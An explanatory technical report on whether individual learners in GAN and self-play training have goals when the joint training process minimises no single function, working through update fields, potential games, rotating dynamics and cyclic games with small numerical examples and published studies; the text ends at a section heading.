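# Whether self-play players have goals when the joint training process has none

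## Training several learners against one another, and the argument at issue

Most machine learning changes one model to make one number smaller. Some methods train several models together, each with its own number to reduce, and a change that helps one model may hurt another. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network produces artificial images or other samples while a second network tries to tell them from real ones. In self-play, a program learns a game such as chess by playing against itself or earlier versions of itself. Researchers call each learner a player, a term from game theory, and count one network that takes several roles in turn as several players. The joint training process is all the players' updates together, seen as one process that changes all their parameters.

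People often describe a trained model as having whatever goal its training pushed it towards. When several models train against one another, each is pushed in its own direction, and there may be no single number that the joint training reduces. The players can then seem to have goals while the process that shaped them has none. Whether this is right matters for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, because it affects where to look for a goal that could conflict with those intentions.

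### Loss, gradient step and policy

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce a number called the loss, which usually measures how badly the network did on a batch of data. For example, a toy network with a single parameter w might answer the input 2 with 2w. If the right answer is 10 and the loss is the squared error, (2w − 10)², then the loss at w = 4 is 4.

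The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as the parameter increases. Here it is −8, so increasing w lowers the loss. A gradient step moves the parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, w goes from 4 to 4.4 and the loss falls from 4 to 1.44. Real networks have many parameters, and the gradient has one entry for each, but the step works the same way.

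In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment by receiving observations and choosing actions according to a rule called its policy (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). In current systems the policy is usually a trained network. Texts on the subject use rewards, which training increases, and some work on games uses profits. This report uses losses from here on, where a loss is the negative of a reward.

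### One training step of a GAN

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method with a comparison to counterfeiters and police. The generator G, like a counterfeiter, turns a list of random numbers z into a sample G(z), such as an image. The discriminator D, like the police, takes a real or generated image x and returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real.

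A training step begins with a batch of random lists, which the generator turns into a batch of fakes, and an equally large batch of real images from the training data. The training program computes the discriminator's loss,

loss of D = −½ · mean of log D(x) − ½ · mean of log(1 − D(G(z))),

where the first mean runs over the real images and the second over the fakes. This number is small when real images score near 1 and fakes near 0. A gradient step then changes the discriminator's parameters to make it smaller.

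The generator's turn comes next, with fresh random lists. In the simplest version its loss is the discriminator's loss with the sign reversed, so one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. That version works badly when the discriminator rejects every fake with confidence, since the slope of the generator's loss is then nearly flat and a gradient step has almost nothing to follow. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a substitute, which Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) writes as

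loss of G = −½ · mean of log D(G(z)).

To reduce the generator's loss, the program calculates how to change each pixel of a fake to raise the discriminator's score, and from that how to change each of the generator's parameters. It adjusts those parameters and leaves the discriminator's unchanged. In their 2014 experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator once, then the generator once, and repeated. The tutorial instead recommends computing both gradients at once and updating both players together.

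### One training step of self-play

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting from random play and the rules. Its single network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of how the game will end, v.

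The network first plays a game with itself. Before every move, for whichever side is to play, a search runs through many simulated continuations, favouring moves that the network rates as probable or promising. The search ends in a new set of move probabilities, π, and the program picks its move from these. When the game is over the rules supply a result r: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Gradient descent then reduces

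(r − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those produced by the search. The third keeps the parameters, θ, from growing large. No term directly rewards winning. Training pushes the network toward winning through the search, which favors moves with a high predicted result. The updated network then plays both sides in the next games. Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 training steps for each type of game, with batches of 4,096.

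Other systems choose the opponent differently. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, generated its training games with the best version so far, and a newer version replaced that one only after winning 55% of their games. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a general scheme in which each round trains a new policy against opponents drawn from a population of policies, then adds the new policy to that population. Self-play is also used outside board games. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) lists several recent uses with large language models, including a method in which one model alternately sets tasks and solves them, so that a single network acts as two players.

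### What "given the others" means

Every update described so far is computed as if the other player will stay as it is. The gradient of the generator's loss gives the small change to the generator that would lower that loss against the discriminator's current parameters, but the discriminator is about to change too.

A made-up case with one real image and one fake shows the effect. Its steps are far larger than real ones to make the numbers easy to read, and the logarithms are natural.

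| Moment | D's score for the real image | D's score for the fake | Loss of D | Loss of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.290 | 0.602 |
| After the discriminator's step | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.193 | 0.805 |
| After the generator's step | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.297 | 0.525 |

The discriminator's step cut its loss from 0.290 to 0.193, and the generator's step cut its own from 0.805 to 0.525. Yet the discriminator ends the round with a slightly higher loss than it had at the start, because the generator's step more than undid the gain. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes this as a general feature of games, in which a step that lowers one player's loss can raise the other's. The table does not show whether some third quantity, belonging to neither player, fell throughout, which is the subject of Premise 1 of the argument below.

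In self-play, the supposition that the other player stays fixed is sometimes a literal part of the procedure. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which one player's policy is frozen while the other adapts to it, and then they swap. A known drawback is that a player can adapt so closely to its current opponent that it can no longer beat older ones. AlphaZero freezes nothing between updates. Each update treats the search probabilities and the result as fixed targets, but both came from games that the same network played, and the updated network will play the next games. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that, for any one learner, the other learners are part of its environment, so the environment keeps changing as it learns.

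Training may still settle at an equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Each player's assumption that the others will stay the same is then correct, since none of them has a reason to change. Nothing so far guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium.

### The argument

The argument under examination has three premises:

1. The joint training process reduces no single function.
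2. Each player, by reducing its own loss, has a goal.
3. A process that reduces no single function has no goal.

Therefore the players have goals and the process has none.

Premise 1 concerns the update field, the rule that gives, for each setting of all the parameters, the direction in which training moves them. With a single learner, this direction is downhill on the loss. With several, each block of parameters follows a different loss. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) write in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* that there is in general no reason to expect the combined field to be the gradient of any one function, and they count GANs among a growing set of methods that do not optimise a single objective. A function whose downhill direction matched the joint update everywhere would be a potential, and there is an exact test for whether one exists. For self-play, Balduzzi, Garnelo and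 colleagues (2019) raise a different doubt in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. In non-transitive games, such as rock-paper-scissors, A can beat B and B beat C while C beats A. They write that the objective is then no longer clear, because one wants the players to get stronger but "against whom is unclear".

Premise 2 is close to how researchers in the field ordinarily talk. Letcher and colleagues define a player as something that controls its own parameters and "aims to minimize its loss". Zhang and colleagues call a high total reward the "ultimate goal" of each agent. Neither group argues for this wording, and their purposes don't require them to.

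Premise 3 is the least often stated. The nearest published version is in *Smooth Markets* (Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020), which studies games whose players gain only at one another's expense, apart from a private term in each player's payoff. Balduzzi and colleagues write that such a game "does not optimize any single function", and that the collective is not rational because its members do not optimise a shared objective. The first claim is premise 1 for one class of games. The second is close to premise 3, but Balduzzi and colleagues deny that the collective is rational, while the argument needs to deny that it has a goal.

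Premise 2 alone implies that the players have goals, and premises 1 and 3 together imply that the training process has none. A critic could therefore accept either half of the conclusion and reject the other.

Premises 2 and 3 also link reducing a function to having a goal. According to premise 2, reducing a function is enough for having a goal, while according to premise 3 it is necessary. An argument for one premise is therefore not by itself an argument for the other. The discussion below tests the premises in the order listed.

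### Four things that are easy to confuse

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "goal", which people use for at least four different things around a system like a GAN.

One is a player's loss, and the GAN has two, given by the formulas above. A loss is part of the training procedure. The training program computes it and adjusts the network accordingly, and no one needs to compute it again once training stops. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* notes that the generator's loss makes no direct reference to the training data, so whatever the generator learns about real images comes through the discriminator.

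A trained player's goal, if it has one, is an outcome that its behaviour is directed at. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a paper on AI safety, distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if it optimises for anything. For example, a designer chose a bottle cap's shape because it keeps water in, but the cap does not search for ways to keep water in. The generator's goal might be to make images that pass as real, or to make images that this one discriminator scores highly. It might also have no goal, if the finished network merely turns random numbers into pictures. Likewise, the discriminator may or may not have the goal of telling real images from fake ones.

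If the whole process had a goal, it would belong to the generator and discriminator together, or to the training that updates them both. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) discuss the related possibility that simple agents may form a collective agent, a group whose joint behaviour can be predicted by treating it as a single agent with goals distinct from any member's. For the GAN, an obvious candidate for such a goal is the equilibrium that Goodfellow and colleagues identified for idealised players of unlimited capacity, where the generator's samples follow exactly the same distribution as the real data and the discriminator answers ½ to every input. The discriminator's loss is not at its minimum there, because it would be lower against a generator whose fakes were easy to spot.

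The developer's purpose is what the people who run the training want from it. With a GAN they usually want a good generator. The discriminator is there to train it, so a perfect discriminator facing a bad generator would count as a failure. Hubinger and colleagues also name this sense separately, as the intended goal of the programmers, and use "purpose" for what training selects a system to do, which this report treats under the loss. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes "the goal of GANs" as learning the sampler that defines the generator, which shows how easy it is to confuse these senses. The description is plainly true of what researchers want, but it would need an argument if it were about the generator or the joint process.

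## When a joint training process has an objective and when it has none

Premise 1 is that the joint training process reduces no single function. When each player has its own parameters, as the generator and discriminator of a GAN do, this can be checked with calculus, and by hand for small games. (The next section covers the case where one network plays every role.) Whether the premise holds depends on the losses and on the order in which training updates the players. It also depends on what counts as reducing a function, which the premise leaves vague.

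### The update field and the symmetry test

Put all the parameters of all the players in one long list w. Player i controls one stretch of the list and has a loss ℓᵢ(w), which may depend on the whole list. The update field is then

u(w) = (−∇₁ℓ₁(w), −∇₂ℓ₂(w), …, −∇ₙℓₙ(w)),

where ∇ᵢ collects the slopes of player i's loss with respect to player i's own parameters. A potential is a function φ(w) for which u = −∇φ at every w. If one exists, the whole joint process is ordinary gradient descent on φ, even though no player's loss need be φ.

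To see how the test works, take two players with one parameter each, x and y, and call the two parts of the field u_x and u_y: the push that training gives x and the push that it gives y. If there is a potential, then u_x = −∂φ/∂x and u_y = −∂φ/∂y. Now differentiate u_x with respect to y, and u_y with respect to x. Both give the same second derivative of φ, because the order of differentiation makes no difference. So a potential requires

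∂u_x/∂y = ∂u_y/∂x.

For a potential to exist, a small change in y must alter the push on x exactly as much as an equal change in x alters the push on y. With more parameters, the matrix of the field's derivatives must be symmetric, meaning that it equals its own mirror image across the diagonal. Conversely, if the parameters can take any real values and the matrix is symmetric everywhere, a potential exists. Letcher and colleagues define potential games by this symmetry. The entries that involve only one player's parameters are always symmetric because they are second derivatives of a single loss, so any asymmetry must come from the entries that link two players.

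Competition alone doesn't prevent joint training from having an objective. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which one player controls x and has the loss x² + y², while the other controls y and has the loss −(x² + y²), so whatever one loses the other gains. The slope of each player's loss in its own parameter doesn't depend on the other's parameter. Both cross derivatives are therefore zero, and the game has the potential x² − y².

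### A game that goes round in circles

Now let the first player control x with the loss xy, and the second control y with the loss −xy. The slope of the first loss in x is y, and the slope of the second in y is −x, so the update field is (−y, x). The derivative of the update to x with respect to y is −1, and the derivative of the update to y with respect to x is 1. Because these derivatives differ, the field has no potential.

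The game has one equilibrium, at x = y = 0. If training follows the field in infinitely small steps, the squared distance from that point, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so the parameters move in a circle and return to where they started. This rules out a potential and, more generally, any function of the parameters that falls continuously during training. Such a function would have to be lower after one lap than at the start, but its value would be the same because the parameters are the same.

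Real training takes finite steps. With steps of 0.1, each update replaces x by x − 0.1y and y by y + 0.1x, both computed from the old values. From (1, 0) the first step leads to (1, 0.1), and the squared distance from the origin grows from 1 to 1.01. For a step size r, every step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + r², whatever the starting point, because (x − ry)² + (y + rx)² = (1 + r²)(x² + y²). *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities* (2018) derives this factor for a two-parameter part of a simple GAN. With steps of 0.1, the squared distance grows by a factor of about 2.70 over 100 steps, and the distance by about 1.64. Smaller steps slow the outward drift but never reverse it, since 1 + r² exceeds 1 for every step size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the same game to warn that an equilibrium can exist without training ever reaching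 it.

If the players instead update in turn, with y's step using the new x, the outward drift stops. The quantity x² − 0.1xy + y² stays exactly constant, so the parameters keep going around a nearly circular ellipse.

### Settling down without a potential

Add a small penalty on each player's own parameter, with strength ε. The losses become

ℓ₁ = xy + (ε/2)x² and ℓ₂ = −xy + (ε/2)y²,

and the update field becomes (−y − εx, x − εy). Apart from which player carries the minus sign, this is the game that Balduzzi and colleagues give as the simplest example of a smooth market. The cross derivatives are still −1 and 1, so there is still no potential. But the squared distance from the equilibrium now changes at the rate −2ε(x² + y²), which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium itself. The parameters spiral in.

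With finite steps, the penalty has to be strong enough to outweigh the outward drift. The numbers below are for both players taking steps of 0.1 at the same time.

| Penalty ε | Change in squared distance per step | Distance after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1% | 1.64 |
| 0.05 | +0.0025% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.99% | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | −8.75% | 0.01 |

So a process without a potential can still move quite directly toward a particular point. In this game, it even lowers the sum of the two losses, which we can write down beforehand as (ε/2)(x² + y²) and which falls whenever the distance to the origin does. Training never computes that sum, and neither player's update is designed to reduce it.

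The same thing happens in the smallest GANs. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) analyses the Dirac-GAN, a standard test case with one parameter for each network. Without a penalty, its training oscillates. Adding a penalty of any positive strength on the generator makes the joint process converge to the equilibrium when training starts nearby. The proof covers small steps in this toy model and does not establish how far from the equilibrium training can start.

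### What counts as reducing a function

Premise 1 can mean that the joint process has no potential, so it is not gradient descent on any function. It can also mean that no function decreases as training proceeds. The circling game satisfies both readings when the steps are infinitely small. The penalised game satisfies only the first.

Requiring equal cross derivatives is too strict. If the players' losses are xy and 2xy, the cross derivatives are −1 and −2, so the test fails even though the players' interests agree completely. Halving the second player's step size restores the symmetry. The 2018 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues cites an older definition by the game theorists Monderer and Shapley, which allows a separate positive weight for each player. Under that definition, this game has a potential. The losses xy and −xy have no potential under any choice of positive weights, because their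 cross derivatives have opposite signs.

A similar problem arises with a single learner. Balduzzi and colleagues point out in their work on smooth markets that popular training methods such as Adam adjust the step size separately for each parameter, and the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. With one loss this does little harm, because the adjusted update still points downhill, though not in the steepest direction. But on the strict reading, many ordinary networks trained on one loss would count as products of a process with no objective, which is not what anyone who puts forward premise 1 means.

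The loose reading, by contrast, is too permissive. By a standard result, whenever training draws every nearby setting of the parameters into an equilibrium, some function falls along the way. Even the circling game has such a function once the steps are finite. With steps of 0.1, the parameters drift away from the equilibrium, so minus the squared distance from it falls at every step. It would be silly to call that an objective, because a function that one can write down only after working out where training goes doesn't explain why it goes there.

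A more useful version of premise 1 lies in between and concerns whether the update rule reliably lowers some function stated beforehand in terms of the losses or the data. In the penalised game it lowers the sum of the losses, provided the steps are small enough, but the circling game has no such function. The question is harder to settle for larger games, and for most GANs nobody has proved it either way.

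Having a potential, for its part, is no guarantee of good behaviour. Balduzzi and colleagues show this with a game whose losses, once their profits are turned into losses, are

ℓ₁ = −xy + (ε/2)x² and ℓ₂ = −xy + (ε/2)y².

The push on x is y − εx and the push on y is x − εy. Both cross derivatives are 1, so there is a potential, −xy + (ε/2)(x² + y²). For small ε it has no minimum, because along the line x = y it equals −(1 − ε)x², which decreases without bound. With ε = 0.1 and steps of 0.1, starting from x = y = 1, each step multiplies both parameters by 1.09, and after 100 steps both are about 5,500.

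Each player's training problem is well behaved on its own, since its loss has a single finite minimum for any fixed value of the other's parameter. The first player's minimum is at x = 10y and the second's is at y = 10x, so every move by one player shifts the other's minimum further out. The point x = y = 0 is an equilibrium here too, because neither player can lower its loss by moving alone, but both losses fall if the players move away from it together in the same direction. The worst-behaved game in this section therefore has an objective in the strictest sense.

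### Splitting the field into a downhill part and a turning part

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric matrix and an antisymmetric one, whose entries change sign when mirrored across the diagonal. Letcher and colleagues split the matrix of the update field's derivatives this way. In the penalised game, the symmetric part has −ε in both diagonal entries and pulls the parameters inward, while the antisymmetric part has −1 and 1 off the diagonal and turns them. When the symmetric part is zero everywhere, they call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations for frictionless motion in physics. Training in infinitely small steps then conserves half the squared length of the update field, just as frictionless motion conserves energy. Letcher and colleagues also use the split to build a corrected training rule that counteracts the turning. For the losses xy and −xy, the correction adds the same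 inward pull as the penalty above.

At any one setting of the parameters, the matrix can be split into an objective and a rotation. The same split does not generally work for the whole game, because the pieces found at different settings may not combine into one potential game and one Hamiltonian game whose fields add up to the given one, as Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Decomposition of Differential Game*. They instead split the field into a part with a potential and a remainder on which gradient descent may run off to infinity or keep returning close to its starting point. The share of rotation is therefore a local measurement, which can differ from one point in training to another.

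### How the training schedule can create an objective

In every case so far, both players took small steps. If the second player in the penalised game instead moves all the way to its best y before each step of x, its loss −xy + (ε/2)y² gives y = x/ε. The push on x then becomes −(1/ε + ε)x, so the first player is doing gradient descent on ½(1/ε + ε)x². With ε = 0.1 and steps of 0.01, x shrinks toward zero by about 10 percent a step without circling. The losses are the same as before, but training now minimises a single function because x completely determines y.

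Goodfellow and colleagues proved the corresponding result for GANs in 2014. Fix the generator, and write p(x) for the probability of a sample x in the real data and g(x) for its probability under the generator. If the discriminator has unlimited capacity, its best answer is

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)).

Substituting this into the discriminator's loss from the previous section gives log 2 − JS(p, g), where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is the average of how far each distribution is from a half-and-half mixture of the two. It is 0 when the distributions agree and log 2, about 0.693, when they do not overlap at all. In the simplest version of the GAN, the generator's loss is minus the discriminator's, or JS(p, g) − log 2. The generator therefore reduces one fixed function of its parameters, which is a kind of distance between the fakes and the real data.

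For example, suppose that a coin lands heads half the time in the real data, while the generator produces heads 90 percent of the time. The best discriminator gives heads a score of 0.36 and tails a score of 0.83, and the divergence is 0.102. If the generator cuts its share of heads to 60 percent and the discriminator adjusts fully, the divergence drops to 0.005. At 50 percent it is zero.

When the discriminator is trained to its best point before each generator step, treating it as fixed introduces no error into the generator's slope. A small change to the discriminator at that point has almost no effect on its loss, so the slope computed with the discriminator frozen is also the true slope of the divergence. When the two networks take small steps in turn, the discriminator lags behind and its scores reflect earlier generators as well as the current one, so the generator's slope is no longer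 that of the divergence.

Developers still have reasons to prefer small steps. According to *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), training a discriminator to its optimum before every generator step may take too much computation, and it also causes the flat slope that affects the simplest version of the GAN. The slope is flat because the divergence stays at log 2 whatever the generator does, as long as real and generated data do not overlap.

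Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) tested this problem in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*. Their real data lay on a straight line in a high-dimensional space, and in one run they started the generator on a parallel line. Gradient descent on the divergence would not have moved the generator from that start, but the GAN moved its line onto the data. They trained for 200,000 generator steps in these experiments, normally with 5 discriminator updates per step. Using 100 updates, which brings the discriminator closer to its optimum, gave worse results than using 1, 5 or 10.

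This is good evidence that practical GANs don't work by descending the Jensen–Shannon divergence. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule, because Fedus and colleagues used the substitute generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended for practice. The theorem about the divergence covers only the simplest version, a difference Fedus and colleagues stress themselves. The experiment also excludes only one candidate function, and another might still do.

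### What researchers have measured in real GANs

The rotation seen in a toy game with two parameters might not occur in networks with millions. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) tested whether it does in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained GANs on a mixture of two bell curves, on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), using two sets of losses. Then they examined the parameters that had given the best results in each run.

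They mainly used the eigenvalues of the matrix of the field's derivatives, which describe how the parameters move near a resting point. The real part of an eigenvalue gives how fast the parameters approach or leave the point, and the imaginary part gives how fast they turn around it. The losses xy and −xy have purely imaginary eigenvalues, and the penalty adds a real part that pulls inward. If the process had a potential, the matrix would be symmetric and its eigenvalues would be real, so imaginary parts are direct evidence that it has none. They also rule out a weighted potential, because giving each player a positive weight cannot make real eigenvalues complex.

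Berard and colleagues found eigenvalues with large imaginary parts in nearly all their models. A second measure, based on the angle between the update field and the straight path from the start of training to the best parameters, showed rotation on all the datasets. On the two image datasets it also showed attraction, so the parameters were circling the best parameters while moving closer to them. The amount of rotation depended heavily on the losses. With the standard generator loss, the eigenvalues were close to the purely rotating case, whereas a version with a penalty on the discriminator's slope had many with a strong inward pull. They report these results as plots, and there is no single figure for the share of rotation in a GAN. On the mixture of bell curves, plain gradient descent was unstable, and they had to use a method designed for games.

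Most of the end points were stable, meaning that training started nearby would return to them. But they were not equilibria. In every model the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, so it could have lowered its loss if the discriminator had stayed fixed.

Berard and colleagues use a small example to explain why training does not slide away from such a point. When the generator starts to move down the falling direction, the discriminator's parameter changes in response, which tilts the generator's loss so that the same direction now leads uphill. They compare this to a ball on a saddle that spins fast enough to keep the ball in the middle. This matters for premise 1 because the joint process determines where training settles, and that point would not be a stopping point under either loss alone.

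These results date from 2019 and concern small images. The end points are the best moments of each run, which may not be where training would have settled. Later research has mostly examined how far modern GANs are from equilibrium. In *UCD*, Xia, Xue and colleagues (2025) studied GANs that generate images of a requested class, trained on a collection with 1,000 classes. They reasoned that near equilibrium the discriminator should score a real image highest when it is paired with the correct class label, so the discriminator could also serve as a classifier. In a tuned version of a recent strong GAN, the correct label was among the discriminator's top three only about 10 percent of the time, and among its top ten about 20 percent. Their modified discriminator raised these figures to 40 and 55 percent, and the generated images improved.

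Guessing would put the correct label in the top three 0.3 percent of the time, so the discriminator had learned something, but it was far from ideal by this standard, which is open to doubt. The formula for the best discriminator gives a wrong label a score of zero only if the generator sometimes produces that image under that label. At an exact equilibrium it never does, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero and leaves the score undefined. A low figure may therefore result as much from labels that training never tested as from distance from equilibrium. Xia and colleagues also chose the measure to motivate their own method, and it doesn't detect rotation.

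Direct estimates of the joint motion are rarer. For finite steps, *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) gives the usual criterion, based on the eigenvalues of the map from one step's parameters to the next. Training converges near an equilibrium if all the eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size, and does not converge if any is larger. In the circling game with steps of 0.1, their size is about 1.005, so training does not converge.

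Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2025), in *Limited Memory LRSGA Optimizer to Competitive Optimization*, estimated the largest one from recorded parameters of a GAN trained on MNIST. They found 2.81 with Adam, far into the diverging range, and about 1.12 and 1.14 with two versions of their own method, a descendant of the correction by Letcher and colleagues. The 2.81 is weak evidence about GANs in general, because they ran Adam at 150 times the learning rate that gave its best images. The figures for their own method also exceed 1 by more than the 0.05 they allow for noise. When they removed the correction for rotation entirely, image quality barely changed, which suggests that rotation was not the main obstacle in that small model.

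The problem persists in larger models. *Controlled-Minimax* (2026) reports that a method from control theory suppresses oscillation and speeds up convergence in a well-known image GAN, on photographs of faces, bedrooms and cats. Its comparison uses the Fréchet inception distance, a score that is lower when the statistics of generated and real images match better.

Many GAN researchers rely on this score or similar ones because, as Letcher and colleagues point out, the players' losses are a poor guide to progress when there is no single objective. In the MNIST runs of Foglia and colleagues, Adam brought the score down from above 70 to about 19 over 100 passes through the data, while the generator's loss hovered around 1.3 and the discriminator's settled near 0.8. So a score chosen beforehand, which measures what the developers want from the generator, fell during training, although the update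 rule neither uses it nor guarantees that it will keep falling.

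## One network that plays against itself

The previous section assumed that each player has its own parameters, but AlphaZero uses one network to play both sides, so there is only one learner. This doesn't immediately refute premise 1, even though a single learner usually has a single loss to reduce, because the most obvious loss to write down never changes.

### A loss that is always zero

A copy with parameters v has average loss ℓ(v, w) when it plays against a copy with parameters w. In a symmetric zero-sum game, both sides have the same options and whatever one loses the other gains, so ℓ(v, w) = −ℓ(w, v). Chess fits this description if each copy plays White half the time. When both copies have the same parameters, the equation becomes ℓ(w, w) = −ℓ(w, w), so the average loss is zero however well or badly the network plays.

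Gradient descent on ℓ(w, w) would therefore leave the weights unchanged. Any change that makes the network better at beating its opponent also makes the opponent better, and the two effects on the loss cancel.

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, prove that a careless training program can produce this cancellation. In their games, a table gives the payoffs for every pair of choices, and a language model writes one answer containing a strategy for each side. Their training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and pushes the model toward those that beat the group's average and away from those that fall below it. Suppose the program scores every answer twice, once as the first player with loss r and once as the second with loss −r, and puts all the scores in one group. The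 average is then exactly zero, and the push toward each answer equals the push away from it, so the model learns nothing about the game from any batch. The proof does not cover programs that use separate copies of the model or compare the two roles in separate groups.

Working self-play avoids the cancellation by treating the two copies differently. The program asks how the loss would change if only the first copy moved, and it changes the network accordingly:

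u(w) = −∇₁ℓ(w, w),

where ∇₁ collects the slopes with respect to the first copy's parameters alone. Then the opponent receives the new parameters too, and the loss returns to zero. Each step improves the network against what it was a moment earlier. Whether many such steps add up to anything depends on the game.

### Games in which strength is a single number

In their work on open-ended learning, Balduzzi and colleagues describe two extremes. At one of them, every network has a strength f, and the loss is simply the difference:

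ℓ(v, w) = f(w) − f(v).

A running race is like this if the loss is the number of seconds by which a runner finishes behind its opponent. The opponent's strength f(w) doesn't depend on v, so it drops out of the gradient, and the update is ∇f(w). Self-play is then ordinary gradient descent on −f, so premise 1 is false for this kind of game. A network trained only to outrun its own copy learns to run faster, even though nobody has to write f down and the training program never computes it.

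Any opponent would work equally well in such a race, but self-play has an advantage in games with only a winner and a loser. Under the Elo system used for chess ratings, the probability p that one player beats another is an S-shaped function of the difference in their strength. The slope that training follows is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in an even match but only about 0.01 for a player that already wins 99 percent of its games. A player training against a fixed weak opponent therefore soon has almost nothing to learn from. In self-play p is always one half, so the update is always the same multiple of ∇f, and −f is again the objective.

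Having an objective does not guarantee a good result. According to *DiffFP* (2025), a paper on self-play for continuous control, progress can stall even in transitive games (those without cycles) because training gets stuck in a local minimum or the network cannot represent a better policy.

### The disc game

At the other extreme, a network has two parameters, which one can picture as a point on a disc. Its loss against w is

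ℓ(v, w) = v₂w₁ − v₁w₂,

which is the score that Balduzzi and colleagues use, v₁w₂ − v₂w₁, with its sign reversed. The slope in v₁ is −w₂ and the slope in v₂ is w₁, so the update is (w₂, −w₁). This is the circling game of the previous section, run clockwise, with one network's two parameters in place of two players with one parameter each. So it has no potential, and with infinitely small steps the network goes round for ever.

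With steps of 0.1, each update turns the network by about 5.7 degrees. Every version beats the one before it. The first 31 versions beat the network that training started from, but the next 32 lose to it. After 63 steps, the network has made almost exactly one full turn. Because the steps are finite, they also move the network outward until it reaches the edge of the disc, where it keeps turning. The center of the disc is an equilibrium, since a network there ties with every opponent, but self-play doesn't move toward it.

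Balduzzi and colleagues call a game cyclic if every network's average score against all possible opponents is zero. Wins against some opponents always come with losses against others, so no network is stronger than any other on average. Premise 1 holds here in both senses from the previous section, even though there is only one learner.

Whether self-play converges depends on the training rule as well as the game. *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026) studies policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating the current policies and improving them. If both players update in the same way, the plain version can cycle. The paper proposes a simple variant and proves that it converges to the equilibrium from any starting point. Without such a change, self-play usually has no guarantee of converging. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) shows, for a class of games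 with several players, that if gradient self-play does converge, it reaches an equilibrium where all players use the same policy.

### Games that mix strength and cycles

Few games are purely transitive or cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. A network's strength in the transitive part is its average score against all opponents, and the cyclic part is whatever remains. This measure of strength depends partly on which opponents are included and how much each one counts.

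Sometimes the cycles do no harm. Suppose a network has one parameter for strength and two others that play the disc game. Self-play then makes the network stronger at every step while the other two parameters cycle. No potential exists, but someone who knew the game could have named strength as the objective beforehand.

The result is different if the same parameter affects both. Take the disc game with radius 1 and add a small bonus for a large first parameter:

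ℓ(v, w) = 0.1(w₁ − v₁) + v₂w₁ − v₁w₂.

The update is (0.1 + w₂, −w₁), and with infinitely small steps the network circles the point (0, −0.1). Its average strength, 0.1 × w₁, rises and falls on every lap.

In this game the network at (1, 0) is the strongest on average because it has the largest first parameter, but it loses to the network at (0, −1) by 0.9. The network at (0, −0.1) ties with every other network, although its average strength is only zero. A developer should choose (1, 0) for the best results against typical opponents and (0, −0.1) to guard against a clever one, but self-play doesn't lead to either network.

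Balduzzi and colleagues describe self-play as setting and mastering a series of objectives, none specified in advance. This works if beating the latest version of the network implies beating all the earlier ones. In non-transitive games it may not, and they write that "there is no longer a clear objective". Each update still has a definite direction, but there is no single ranking by which to judge whether a long run of updates has made progress.

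They judge collections of networks instead of single ones. Two collections play each other, each using its best mixture of members, and the result is their relative performance. Adding a member never lowers a collection's performance by this measure, so it provides the ranking that individual networks lack.

Balduzzi and colleagues then compared four training methods on two games with many cycles. In Colonel Blotto, each player spreads ten coins over three areas and wins by taking the most areas. In the other, a smooth relative of Blotto, players place servers to attract customers. Their new method, which trains the useful members of a collection of players against the members they already beat or tie, did best across a wide range of computing budgets. Plain self-play did worst.

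Part of that gap arises because self-play outputs only its final network. When Balduzzi and colleagues included all the earlier versions, self-play was still last in the server game, by a smaller margin, but in Blotto it slightly beat two of the other methods. In Blotto, self-play had evidently found useful strategies and then stopped using them. These results show what can happen when cycles dominate, but they are weak evidence about chess or Go, because Balduzzi and colleagues chose Blotto and the server game for being highly non-transitive.

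### How cyclic are real board games?

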